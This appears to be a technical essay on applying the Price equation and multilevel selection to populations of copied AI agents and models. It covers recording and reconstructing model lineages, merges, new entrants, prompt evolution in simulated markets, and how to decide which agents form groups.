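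The analyst can narrow the choice of unit by finding which layer carries the trait from one copy to the next. If a fresh copy of A1 with the same prompt and an empty memory still writes notes, the habit doesn't depend on the memory file. Running the same prompt on a different model then shows whether the habit comes from the prompt or the weights. If the prompt carries it, prompts are the natural unit, and habits that an agent picks up while running may never reach its copies.

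Ancestors and descendants don't have to be the same sort of thing. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration*, a paper on the Price equation for open populations, gives the example of whole organisms as ancestors and single sets of chromosomes as descendants. An analyst could likewise treat agents as ancestors and prompts as descendants, if the trait can be scored on both.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face. The base model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tuned versions (trained further) and thirteen are quantisations (compressed to need less memory). Its fitness is 18 if a compressed copy counts as a new model and 5 if it doesn't. Only two of the eighteen have children of their own, and both are fine-tuned versions.

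### Launchers and templates

The identifier of the run that launched an agent is the most convenient evidence of its parentage, but an agent can launch copies of other agents. Suppose A1, the coordinator of team A, launches two copies of itself and two of A4, and A4 launches a third copy of itself. An analyst who treats the launcher as the parent would count four copies of A1 and one of A4, instead of two and three.

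Team A's average fitness is still 2.25, so the between-team term stays at +0.125. Inside team A, the average of w times z rises from 1.5 to 2, and the covariance rises from −0.1875 to +0.3125. Team B's covariance is still −0.1875. The average of the two covariances is 0.0625, which gives a within-team term of +0.042 instead of −0.125. Two of A1's four supposed copies don't write notes, so A1 appears to pass on its habit only half the time. This makes the transmission term −0.167, although every copy kept its parent's habit.

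| Record of descent | Between teams | Within teams | Transmission | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct links | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of A4's copies logged as A1's | +0.125 | +0.042 | −0.167 | 0 |
| Links to A4's three copies missing | +0.083 | +0.083 | 0 | −0.167 |
| A quarter of all links replaced at random (average result) | +0.094 | −0.094 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to zero, the true change, so checking the total against the next population won't reveal the error. Random errors only shrink the two selection terms here. Errors correlated with the trait distort the terms more and can reverse the sign of one. In the third row, A4 appears to have left no descendants, and its copies appear to be newcomers that don't write notes.

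An operator can usually repair these links by comparing each new copy's prompt with those of its possible parents. This fails if several agents share a prompt, but if they also share memory and weights, which one is chosen as the parent makes little difference to the trait.

### Parents that developers report themselves

Outsiders who study published models have to rely on what developers disclose. On Hugging Face, a developer can add a tag that names the base model and the kind of derivation, such as fine-tuning. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that the tag is optional and that the site has no way to verify it. Even without intent to deceive, a developer may omit the tag or get it wrong, or a third party may re-upload the model without it. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage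 Recovery*, found that most documentation on the site doesn't give accurate information about heritage.

Some errors in recorded parentage are deliberate. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two cases. Somebody may steal a model, train it further and present the result as their own, or may falsely claim to own the parent of a successful model, perhaps by submitting a copy of its grandparent. A developer who builds on a model with a restrictive licence also has a reason to hide the parent, so missing links may be more common for some licences than for others. A study of how licences change between parent and child would then miss the cases in which somebody ignored the licence and hid the parent.

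Shang and colleagues propose a test of whether a model descends from its claimed parent. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights from which the parent's training began, which gives a third model that represents what the child lost or changed. They then give all three models the same probes and turn the responses into lists of numbers. If the claim is true, the parent's numbers should match the combined numbers of the child and the third model. The test needs the weights of both models and the parent's starting weights, so it suits a legal dispute better than a survey of a million models.

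### Recovering a family tree

MoTHer, a method by Horwitz and colleagues, reconstructs the whole tree from the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, so models with similar weights are probably close relatives. Distance doesn't show which model came first, so MoTHer also uses kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution lies in its extremes, which changes in a consistent direction as models are trained further. It then finds the directed tree that best fits both measures.

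PhyloLM, a 2025 method by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, needs only the text that models produce. It measures the similarity between each pair of models' outputs and joins the closest models into a tree, as biologists do with species. According to Ogawa and colleagues, the tree has no root and the known models appear only at the tips of its branches. The tree can therefore show that two models are related but can't identify one as the other's parent, so it can't be used to count descendants.

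Similarity is also poor evidence of parentage because, if the analyst matches copies to parents by the trait under study, the trait will always seem to pass on perfectly. Suppose that one of A4's three copies starts to write notes, so that the true terms are +0.125 between teams, −0.125 within teams and +0.083 for transmission. An analyst who links each copy to the most similar agent in its team will record that copy as the offspring of a note-writer, say A1. The within-team term then becomes −0.042 and the transmission term becomes zero.

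### How TRACE-Edge works

Ogawa and colleagues' method, TRACE-Edge, requires a model's log-likelihoods, which measure the probability the model assigns to a given text. It does not use weights or the similarity of outputs. Some companies provide log-likelihoods through their services even when they keep the weights private.

Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples makes those examples more probable under the model, and models later trained from it tend to keep some of the increase. To infer how two models, f and m, are related, the method takes 100 examples of each task and calculates their average log-likelihood per token under each model. The difference, δ, is positive if m fits the task better than f does. If f is m's parent, δ should be large for the one task on which the developer trained m and close to zero for the others. If f is m's grandparent, δ should be large for two tasks. If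 f is m's child, at least one δ should be negative. If the two models are on separate branches, some values should be positive and others negative.

The method combines the differences into a score for each possible parent:

score = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest differences, and δ_min is the smallest. Suppose a developer trains model M from a base model on mathematics, then trains model T from M on translation.

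| Possible parent and child | Mathematics | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, M | +0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Base, T | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| M, T | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| T, M | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

TRACE-Edge picks the tree with the highest total score. The true tree, in which M comes from the base and T from M, scores 1.3. A tree in which both come directly from the base scores 1.1.

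Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees they had built from three open-weight base models. Most had seven models and two generations of fine-tuning, and five had nine models and three generations. The scores below are the share of models for which each method found the right parent. Random guessing would score 0.167 on the smaller trees and 0.125 on the larger ones.

| Method | Probed with the fine-tuning examples | Probed with other examples of the same tasks |
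|---|---|---|
| Assume that every model comes directly from the base | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Similarity of outputs | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |

TRACE-Set, a related method, estimates which tasks each model has trained on and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter. With the fine-tuning examples, it does better than TRACE-Edge, but it needs a threshold, which the researchers tuned on other trees.

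TRACE-Edge's result of 0.74 is well above chance, but it depends on the fine-tuning examples, which an outsider would seldom have. With other examples of the same tasks, the method is only slightly better than output similarity, and on the trees built from the larger Llama model it found 23% of parents, while assigning every model to the base finds 33%. The method mainly detects whether a model was trained on the exact texts used as probes. When the probes are new texts, the traces of an ancestor's training fade first, and those are the traces needed to distinguish a parent from a grandparent.

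The test was also easier than a real archive would be. The researchers supplied the base model and the list of tasks, every model in each tree was present, and no model had two parents. If a developer has deleted a model's parent, the best available answer is the grandparent, and using it has the same effect on the Price equation as lengthening the time step.

Access to weights makes the problem much easier. In the same trees, simply comparing the distances between models' weights recovered every link, but not which model in each pair was the parent. A developer with its own dated checkpoints could therefore rebuild most of its models' family tree after losing the records, while an outsider who can only query a model could not.

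### Merges

Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, and operators can merge two agents by combining their prompts or memory files. A merged model or agent has more than one parent, so TRACE-Edge and the tree analysis by Laufer and colleagues both exclude merges. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction, and they found that merges are considerably rarer on Hugging Face than other forms of derivation. Merges may be more common among prompts and memory files, which anyone can combine with a text editor.

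Suppose the operator launches only two plain copies of A4 and replaces the third with a new agent that combines the prompts of A4 and B1. This agent writes notes. Seven of the twelve new agents now write notes, so the average rises by 0.083. The analyst has to decide how much of the combined agent to attribute to each parent.

| Credit for the merged agent | Between teams | Within teams | Transmission |
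|---|---|---|---|
| All to A4 | +0.125 | −0.125 | +0.083 |
| Half to each | +0.104 | −0.063 | +0.042 |
| All to B1 | +0.083 | 0 | 0 |

If A4 gets all the credit as parent, a parent without the note-writing habit has a child with it, and the rise in the habit looks like transmission. If B1 gets all the credit, it passed the habit on faithfully, and selection between teams explains the rise. Splitting the credit equally is a convention. The analyst could instead delete each parent's half of the merged prompt in turn and see which deletion stops the new agent writing notes, but using that result to assign credit would bring back the circularity that Jonathan Birch criticised in models of cultural influence.

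### Entrants

Suppose the operator keeps the twelve copies from the original example and adds four entrants that run on a newly trained model and all write notes. Ten of the sixteen agents now write notes, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The between-team term (+0.125) and the within-team term (−0.125) still cancel, and transmission is still zero. None of these terms can explain the rise, because the entrants don't descend from any of the original eight agents.

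The equation therefore needs a third term, like the entry effect that Andersen and Holm add for new firms. If e is the entrants' share of the new population, then:

change = selection + transmission + e × (entrants' average − average of the other new members)

Here the third term is 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.125, which is the whole change. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's general equation gives the same value. According to *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, Frank later published a simpler version for cases where some descendants have no ancestor.

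The baseline for the entrants is a choice, as it is in the economists' formula for new factories. If one of A4's copies also starts to write notes, the total change is 0.1875, which the formula above splits into 0.083 of transmission and 0.104 of entry. If we instead compare the entrants with the old average of 0.5 and give the other terms a weight of 0.75, transmission is 0.063 and entry is 0.125.

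Whether the four agents are entrants depends on how far back the analyst looks. If the new model trained on transcripts from the eight agents, those eight are fractional parents. An agent whose record was lost can also look like an entrant, as A4's three copies did above. A log should therefore have separate values for "no parent" and "parent unknown".

### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Once the links are known, the analyst can measure how much changes from parent to child. Laufer and colleagues did this for the 1.86 million models then hosted on Hugging Face, using the parents that developers had reported. They treated each model's metadata, a short structured text recording its licence, task, languages and software, as the equivalent of DNA.

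Licences changed in 14.98% of 320,065 inheritances. The task, such as translating text or classifying images, changed in 23%. These rates are high, given that a developer could leave both properties unchanged. The parent's model card, the document that describes the model, was about twice as long as the child's on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated.

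The researchers compared the metadata of relatives, using only fine-tuned models. Members of a family were far more alike than random pairs, but siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes two of them at random. Each child shares eight traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about six or seven, because their changes differ. If both children change the same two traits in the same way, they share all ten with each other and eight with their parent.

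The children of a model tend to depart from it in the same direction, and individual traits show the same pattern. Laufer and colleagues found an order of the twenty most common licences in which 84% of changes ran from earlier to later, broadly from commercial and restrictive licences to permissive ones and to copyleft ones, which require derived works to stay open. If changes were random, about half would fit any given order. For tasks, 95% of changes followed the best order. Languages drifted towards English, and derived models supported fewer languages than their parents.

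Directed change of this kind can transform a population without selection. Suppose half of all models have restrictive licences, half have permissive ones, and every model has exactly one child. If a quarter of the restrictive models' children switch to a permissive licence and 5% of the permissive models' children switch the other way, 15% of all children have a different type of licence from their parent. The share of permissive licences rises from 50% to 60% in one generation and would eventually settle at about 83%. In Mann's version of the equation for categories, the selection term is zero and transmission accounts for the whole rise.

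Laufer and colleagues suggest that the drift reflects pressures from the market and the habits of open-source developers. That is plausible, but those pressures would act on what developers write when they upload a model. To test whether permissive licences are also under selection, an analyst would have to compare how many children models under each licence leave.

Siblings may also resemble each other because developers who fine-tune the same model often use the same software, which fills in some of the metadata for them. And because the researchers sampled pairs, a few popular models strongly affect the results: a model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, as many as 124,750 models with two children each. In one pattern among the larger family groups they examined, parent and child were more alike than siblings. None of these measurements covers how the models behave, so they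 don't show whether a habit like note-writing drifts in a similar way.

### Prompts that evolve in a simulated market

An experiment can measure inherited change in behaviour directly, because the researchers control both descent and selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which were also all that a new agent inherited.

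In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting the results. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but each token the agent wrote cost 1.

The program removed an agent as bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. It then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was given the payment rules. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't work out a strategy.

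Under the rules of the accuracy market, an agent has to be right 80% of the time to break even, and it goes bankrupt if its first three answers are wrong. Under those of the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and one that uses the initial average of 309 goes bankrupt in the fifth round.

The third condition was neutral. There was no money, and each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

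| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

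The prompts show how the populations adapted. In the accuracy market, prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check. In the token market, they included instructions to be silent, and one read "You are a silent calculator".

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nothing there penalised it, which makes this the main result. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral condition as in the markets. Selection against long answers therefore also removed correct ones. Soubki and colleagues call this kind of side effect trait hitchhiking, but here it happened through prompts, without any change to the model's weights.

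### What the neutral condition rules out

The program that rewrites the prompts may introduce mutation bias, a tendency for descendants to differ from their parents in a particular direction. If Claude tends to make any prompt longer and more careful, accuracy will rise over the rounds even if success has no effect on which prompts get copied. In the Price equation, this bias is part of the transmission term.

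The neutral condition removes selection but keeps the rewriting, so it gives an estimate of the bias. Accuracy there rose by 29 percentage points. The p-value for this rise was 0.039, but after correction for the study's twelve tests it was 0.117, above the usual limit of 0.05. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore don't claim a trend, but they say they can't rule out some mutation bias. Ten runs are too few to conclude that there is no bias.

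The control rules out mutation bias as the explanation for the token market. Rewriting alone, if it had any effect, made answers longer and more accurate, but that market ended with shorter answers and an accuracy of 10%, against 67% in the neutral condition. The accuracy market ended at 94%, well above the neutral condition, so selection contributed there too (corrected p = 0.041). Token use also rose in the accuracy market, but the difference from the neutral condition, 443 against 383, could be chance. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection.

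Mutation bias probably contributed less than 29 points to the accuracy market's rise of 57. The neutral condition rose by 29 points, but it replaced about 48 agents in each run, compared with about 19 in the accuracy market, so its prompts were rewritten far more. The 28-point difference between the two rises is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of selection.

The bias may also depend on which prompts are rewritten. The transmission term weights each parent by its fitness, so bias in rewriting the most successful prompts affects it most. In the neutral condition, every prompt is equally likely to be a parent, so the term is roughly a plain average over all prompts. In the accuracy market, the parents are already among the best prompts, and rewriting one that gets 94% of answers right can hardly improve it and may well make it worse. Rewriting could therefore raise accuracy in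 the neutral condition but lower it in the accuracy market.

The experiment recorded every parent, so an analyst could measure the bias directly by comparing each of the roughly 1,150 replacement agents with its parent. But a parent in the top five may have been lucky in its few rounds, and its child will on average be less lucky, so the comparison would show a loss in transmission even if the rewriting changed nothing. Running parent and child again on the same new problems would avoid this error.

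The neutral runs, which had no selection, also show how much descent can change by chance. In 25 rounds, about thirteen of the twenty founding lineages died out and the largest grew from 5% of the population to 32%. An operator who found that a third of its agents descended from one prompt could not infer from this alone that the prompt was better. In eight of the token market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

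Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one type of problem, and used a pilot to tune the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. Their agents never interacted. The experiment shows that a market can change what agents do by selecting on their prompts, but it does not estimate how often this happens among deployed agents.

### Cooperation without a neutral control

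An earlier experiment shows how hard such results are to interpret without a control. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of twelve agents play a game in which one player can give resources to another, who receives twice the amount. All players gain if they all give, but each does better individually by keeping its resources. After twelve rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores before writing their own strategies, so each new agent had up to six parents. The experiment had five runs per model, each lasting ten generations.

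Only the groups that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, and they succeeded in three of their five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. GPT-4o's groups became slightly less generous in all five runs.

A group can become more generous through selection, when generous agents survive more often, or through transmission, when new agents are more generous than the survivors whose advice they read. Suppose that a generation gives 50% on average, its six survivors give 52%, and the six new agents give 56%. The next generation then averages 54%, and selection and transmission each account for 2 points of the 4-point rise.

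For the best run of each model, Vallinder and Hughes compared survivors with the agents that dropped out, and new agents with survivors. Survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run. But Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. The difference between the models could therefore come partly from what each model writes when asked to improve on a strategy. Another complication is that Vallinder and Hughes told the agents in their instructions that the best half would survive.

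To test for mutation bias, Vallinder and Hughes suggest comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. An agent's generosity in this game depends on how the others have behaved, so the same strategy can lead to larger gifts in a generous group. With the same opponents each time, any difference between old and new strategies would come from the strategies themselves. The neutral control that Pilgrim and colleagues later used instead tests what happens over many generations if survival is random. In this kind of game, generosity would still encourage more generosity under random survival, so an experimenter would need both controls.

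An operator could run a version of each test on its own agents. For the neutral control, it would copy and edit randomly chosen prompts in a small separate population, using the same editor and the same rate as in the main population. For the fixed background, it would place each new copy of A4 with the same three teammates A4 had and count how often each copy writes notes.

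## Group membership: which agents belong together

The two-level Price equation holds for any grouping of the agents, even a random one, so the analyst needs a separate reason to treat some agents as a group. The usual reason in biology is that the members' traits affect one another's fitness.

### When agents form a group

*Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) defines groups using the relation "x has its fitness affected by the character of y". This relation divides a population into non-overlapping groups if and only if it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. In team A, this means that A1's trait affects A1's own fitness, that if A1's trait affects A2's fitness then A2's trait affects A1's, and that if A1 affects A2 and A2 affects A3 then A1 affects A3. Selection between groups requires at least two such groups, some with more than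 one member.

The condition refers to absolute fitness. With relative fitness it would be trivial, because an extra copy of A4 lowers every other agent's share of the next population.

The effect must also come from the other agents' traits. Suppose team B gets few copies only because its customer has a small budget. The between-team term is still +0.125, even though the members of team B share a circumstance without affecting one another. An operator could check by stopping A1 from writing notes and seeing whether its teammates' copy counts change. *Cross-Unit Causation and the Identity of Groups* (2022) argues that most theories of group selection require real groups but define them in ways that make it impossible to test whether they are real. The alternatives tend to treat groups as convenient labels, a view many theorists reject.

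A weaker check, which needs no intervention, compares the actual teams with the other ways of dividing the agents. Eight agents can be divided into two teams of four in 35 ways. The actual division gives a between-team term of +0.125, while six others give +0.042, nine give −0.042 and nineteen give zero. If team labels had nothing to do with copy counts, a term this high would come up one time in 35. This suggests that the labels are related to copy counts, but it doesn't show whether team members interacted or only shared the same circumstances. The one-in-35 figure also holds only if the labels existed before the analyst saw the copy counts, since an analyst who searched all 35 divisions for the largest term would always find one.

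### Settings and copied groups

Multilevel selection I and II need different kinds of group. Multilevel selection I needs what we can call interaction groups, which matter only as settings that affect how many copies each member leaves. Multilevel selection II needs copied groups, which are themselves parents, such as a team that an operator saves as a template with its roles, prompts and tools. Damuth and Heisler drew this distinction in 1988, and Okasha later developed it. Damuth and Heisler blame "needless controversy" on researchers who failed to distinguish the different goals of studying selection at several levels (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*).

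To identify an interaction group, a log must record which agents were together while their fitness was being decided, and how many copies each one left. To identify a copied group, it must record which old team each new team came from. A template identifier with a version number would be enough, and equal copy counts for every member would support the conclusion that the team was copied whole. Team A's counts of 2, 2, 2 and 3 don't fit whole-team copying.

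Suppose the operator instead launches two teams from team A's template and one from team B's. Seven of the twelve new agents write notes, so the share of agents that write notes rises by 0.083. Selection between teams accounts for the whole increase, whether we count new agents or new teams, because every member of a team leaves the same number of copies.

The two counts can also disagree. Suppose team A's nine copies in the original example work as one large team, and team B's three as one small team. Each old team then has one descendant team, so counting descendant teams shows no selection among the old teams, but counting agents gives a between-team term of +0.125. Half of all agents still write notes, but the average team's share of note-writers falls from 50% to 33%, because the small team has none.

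Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, argues that this disagreement can't last if groups have a maximum size. If teams were limited to four agents, team A's nine copies would need at least three teams. In the long run, the number of groups a group leaves therefore depends on how many descendants its members leave, and Bourrat regards the choice between the two counts as a matter of convention. Okasha holds that a group's fitness can be independent of its members' fitness. His example is that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how many cells it has. Bourrat concedes that Okasha would be right if group size didn't limit members' reproduction. An operator who sets no limit on team size, or measures fitness over a single month, therefore has a reason to record both counts.

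### Regrouping the eight agents

Suppose that B1 has a team B label but exchanges nearly all its messages with team A. If we group agents by message traffic, one group has five members, with Z = 0.8 and W = 1.8, and the other has three, with Z = 0 and W = 1. The groups differ in size, so we weight them by membership:

Cov(W, Z) = 5/8 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 3/8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

Dividing the between-group covariance by the mean fitness of 1.5 gives a between-group term of +0.100. The covariance is −0.24 inside the larger group and zero inside the smaller group, because none of its agents write notes. Weighting −0.24 by 5/8 and dividing by 1.5 gives a within-group term of −0.100.

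Now suppose that A1, A2, B2 and B3 run on one base model and A3, A4, B1 and B4 on another. Both groups have Z = 0.5 and W = 1.5, so the between-group term is zero. The within-group term is also zero, but only because opposite effects in the two groups cancel. Note-writers leave twice as many copies as the other agents on the first model, and half as many on the second.

| Grouping | Price: between, within | Contextual: group, individual |
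|---|---|---|
| Team label | +0.125, −0.125 | +0.167, −0.167 |
| Message traffic | +0.100, −0.100 | +0.250, −0.250 |
| Base model | 0, 0 | no estimate, 0 |

Moving B1 shrinks the Price terms by a fifth but increases the contextual terms by half. Contextual analysis now compares A4's three copies with an average of 1.5 for the four note-writers in its group, a larger gap than before the move. With the base-model grouping, it can't estimate a group effect, because both groups have the same average trait. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* points out, such statistical tools don't divide a population into groups, so the researcher has to.

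### Markers of membership in a log

The easiest marker of group membership is the team label, which an orchestrating program (the software that launches agents and hands out tasks) attaches to each run. The label fails as a marker if the program uses it for billing or for sorting work. Twenty agents labelled "support" may each serve a different customer and have no effect on one another. Developers also choose which agents to put in a team, so a team of strong agents may do well even if interaction doesn't help them.

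Agents with the same base weights share ancestry and may behave alike because of it, but this doesn't make them interdependent. If two companies run agents on the same model, a note written in one company doesn't help the agents in the other.

Message traffic is some evidence of which agents interact, but agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many users' assistants calling the same rate-limited service. If too many of them use it heavily, it slows down for everyone, even though the assistants cannot communicate with one another. Agents can also exchange messages while barely affecting one another, as when one sends another an automatic status message.

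The analyst also needs a threshold for traffic. Suppose B1 exchanges 60 messages with team A and 20 with team B. With a threshold of 50, B1 joins team A. With a threshold of 10, B1 connects the two teams, so all eight agents form one group and there is no between-group term.

Agents that share memory often fail the test of symmetry. Today's agents may read a file left by an agent that stopped last month, so its notes affect their fitness, but nothing they write can affect its fitness. Permission to open a file is also weak evidence of membership, since a thousand agents may have access and only three may ever read it. A log of who read the file is better evidence.

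Agents that share a budget or reward directly affect each other's fitness. Under soft selection, an extra copy for one member means one fewer for a teammate. But if the company has a single budget of twelve copies for all eight agents, all eight compete with one another and the budget defines only one group. How a team divides its reward also matters. If the agents in each team shared their copies equally, nine in team A and three in team B, the within-team term would be zero and the share of note-writers would rise from 50% to 62.5%.

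Joint replacement, in which several agents stop and their successors start together, is a sign of a copied group. But a midnight server restart looks the same, even though it may replace thousands of unrelated agents. A copied group can also be missed if an operator updates a team one role at a time, because the new team inherits the whole template without a joint replacement. Comparing the roles and prompts of the old and new agents is therefore better than relying on the time of replacement.

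### Overlapping and short-lived groups

The Price equation requires every agent to belong to exactly one group. Godfrey-Smith accepts slightly overlapping groups as an approximation if they have reasonably clear boundaries and strong internal interactions. The analyst then has to remove the overlap before using the equation.

An agent that belongs to two groups can be divided between them. If half of B1 is assigned to each team, team A has 4.5 members and team B has 3.5. The between-team term is then +0.119, which lies between its values with B1 wholly in team B (+0.125) and wholly in team A (+0.100). Dividing B1 equally means assuming that its lack of copies is equally due to both teams. If the term changed sign depending on which team B1 was assigned to, the analyst would have to find out in which team B1's fitness was determined.

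Groups can be temporary. In one of Godfrey-Smith's models, groups form, their members affect one another's fitness, and the groups dissolve into a common pool when their members reproduce. A team that exists for one afternoon can therefore count as a group if its work affects how many copies its members leave.

If agents change teams during the month, their team labels should come from the time of the interactions. If the operator moves an agent into team A as a reward for good results, an analyst who uses end-of-month labels will credit team A with copies that the agent earned elsewhere. The analyst can instead count each agent as a fractional member of each team, in proportion to the work it did there.

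### Neighbourhoods without boundaries

Some populations have local interaction but no groups. Godfrey-Smith considers individuals on a grid, each affecting the fitness of its four nearest neighbours. The relation is symmetric but not transitive, because an individual's neighbours have other neighbours. If we put everyone connected by a chain of interactions into the same group, the whole grid becomes one group.

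We could instead treat each individual as the centre of its own group of five. Every individual then belongs to five groups, so we count its offspring five times. In four of those groups, three quarters of its interactions are with individuals outside the group. Godfrey-Smith concludes that multilevel selection is the wrong description of such a population and that neighbours are part of each individual's environment.

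Agents that pass work along a chain interact only with the agents on either side of them. Suppose the eight agents form a ring of this kind, running from A1 to A4, then B1 to B4 and back to A1. In the original copy counts, agents with two note-writing neighbours average 2.5 copies, those with one average 1.5, and those with none average 0.5. Notes seem to help the neighbours, but the habit doesn't spread, because note-writers and other agents both have one note-writing neighbour on average.

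If A4 and B1 swap places, the four note-writers are next to one another. If the same averages hold, they leave 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 copies, which is eight of the twelve, and their share rises from 50% to 67%. Even if each note-writer left half a copy fewer than a non-writer with the same neighbours, their share would rise to 58%, again with twelve copies in total. Godfrey-Smith emphasises that altruism can spread if altruists tend to interact with other altruists, whether or not there are groups.

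Okasha, as Godfrey-Smith reads him, thinks that contextual analysis detects a kind of group selection in populations like these. The two disagree partly about words, since both accept that neighbours affect fitness. However, a ring contains no team that an operator could promote, retire or save as a template.

For populations with discrete groups, Godfrey-Smith recommends switching between two views. One treats groups as higher-level individuals with their own fitness, and the other treats them as part of each member's environment. He thinks both views are useful for studying how bounded groups first evolve. Operators can see a similar change when agents that used to exchange work with anyone settle into fixed teams.

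### Testing for coordination

If agents affect one another, their behaviour may show it. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this on groups of ten agents that never exchanged a message. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded when the ten numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings between too high and too low, so the agents have to take different roles.

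Riedl's tests use mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information about an outcome is redundant if several agents each provide it, and synergistic if they provide it only in combination. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise. Knowing one choice doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two together determine it, so the information is entirely synergistic.

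One of the tests compares a group with its members. Let V be the group's error (the total minus the target), let X₁ to X₁₀ be the agents' guesses, and write I for mutual information:

score = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

A positive score means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the sum of the separate predictions from the ten guesses. To see what chance alone would produce, Riedl recalculated the score on shuffled records. Some shuffles broke the link between agents and their guesses. Others shifted each agent's record in time, which kept the agent's own pattern but removed its alignment with the others. An analyst could do the same with any log that has a measurement for each agent at each step.

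Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the task instructions. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, occupation and personality. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. After correction for bias, the score was typically above zero in all three conditions. Another measure, of how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error, was clearly above zero only in the third. So whether the agents formed more than a collection of individuals depended on the measure.

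The evidence for any single group was much weaker. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the score, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. Riedl's positive result comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so an operator with one team could learn little from this test.

The score also works poorly for copies of the same agent. Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that cloned or perfectly synchronised components can provide only redundant information. Suppose ten identical agents each predict the group's next error perfectly, and that error carries one bit of information. The score is 1 − 10 = −9, even though the agents are perfectly synchronised. A team whose members share the same weights and prompt may therefore look less like a group by this measure than a team of different agents.

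Riedl and Rosas note that a full decomposition into unique, redundant and synergistic parts becomes intractable with six or more sources, so it can't be done for the eight agents. Riedl therefore used pairs and triples, which can miss coordination that only appears among four or more agents. Researchers also disagree about how to define redundancy, and some of the properties they want from a definition are incompatible.

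Coordination also differs from interdependent fitness. All ten agents in Riedl's game succeed or fail together, so if success determined how many copies they left, they would be a group in Godfrey-Smith's sense regardless of their coordination score. Agents that respond to the same news feed may change their behavior at the same time without affecting how many copies the others leave. In Riedl's data, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the two together did.

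### Groups of 4 and 64

Willis and colleagues assigned group membership themselves, so they did not have to infer it. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by its language model (one of three) and its attitude (Collective or Selfish). The models wrote strategies in words and then translated them into code, so the researchers could run games among hundreds of agents without querying a model in every round.

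In each generation, the program drew random groups of 4 or 64 until every agent had played four games of 20 rounds. Each user then compared payoffs with a random user from the whole population and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, and the researchers repeated it 100 times for each game and group size.

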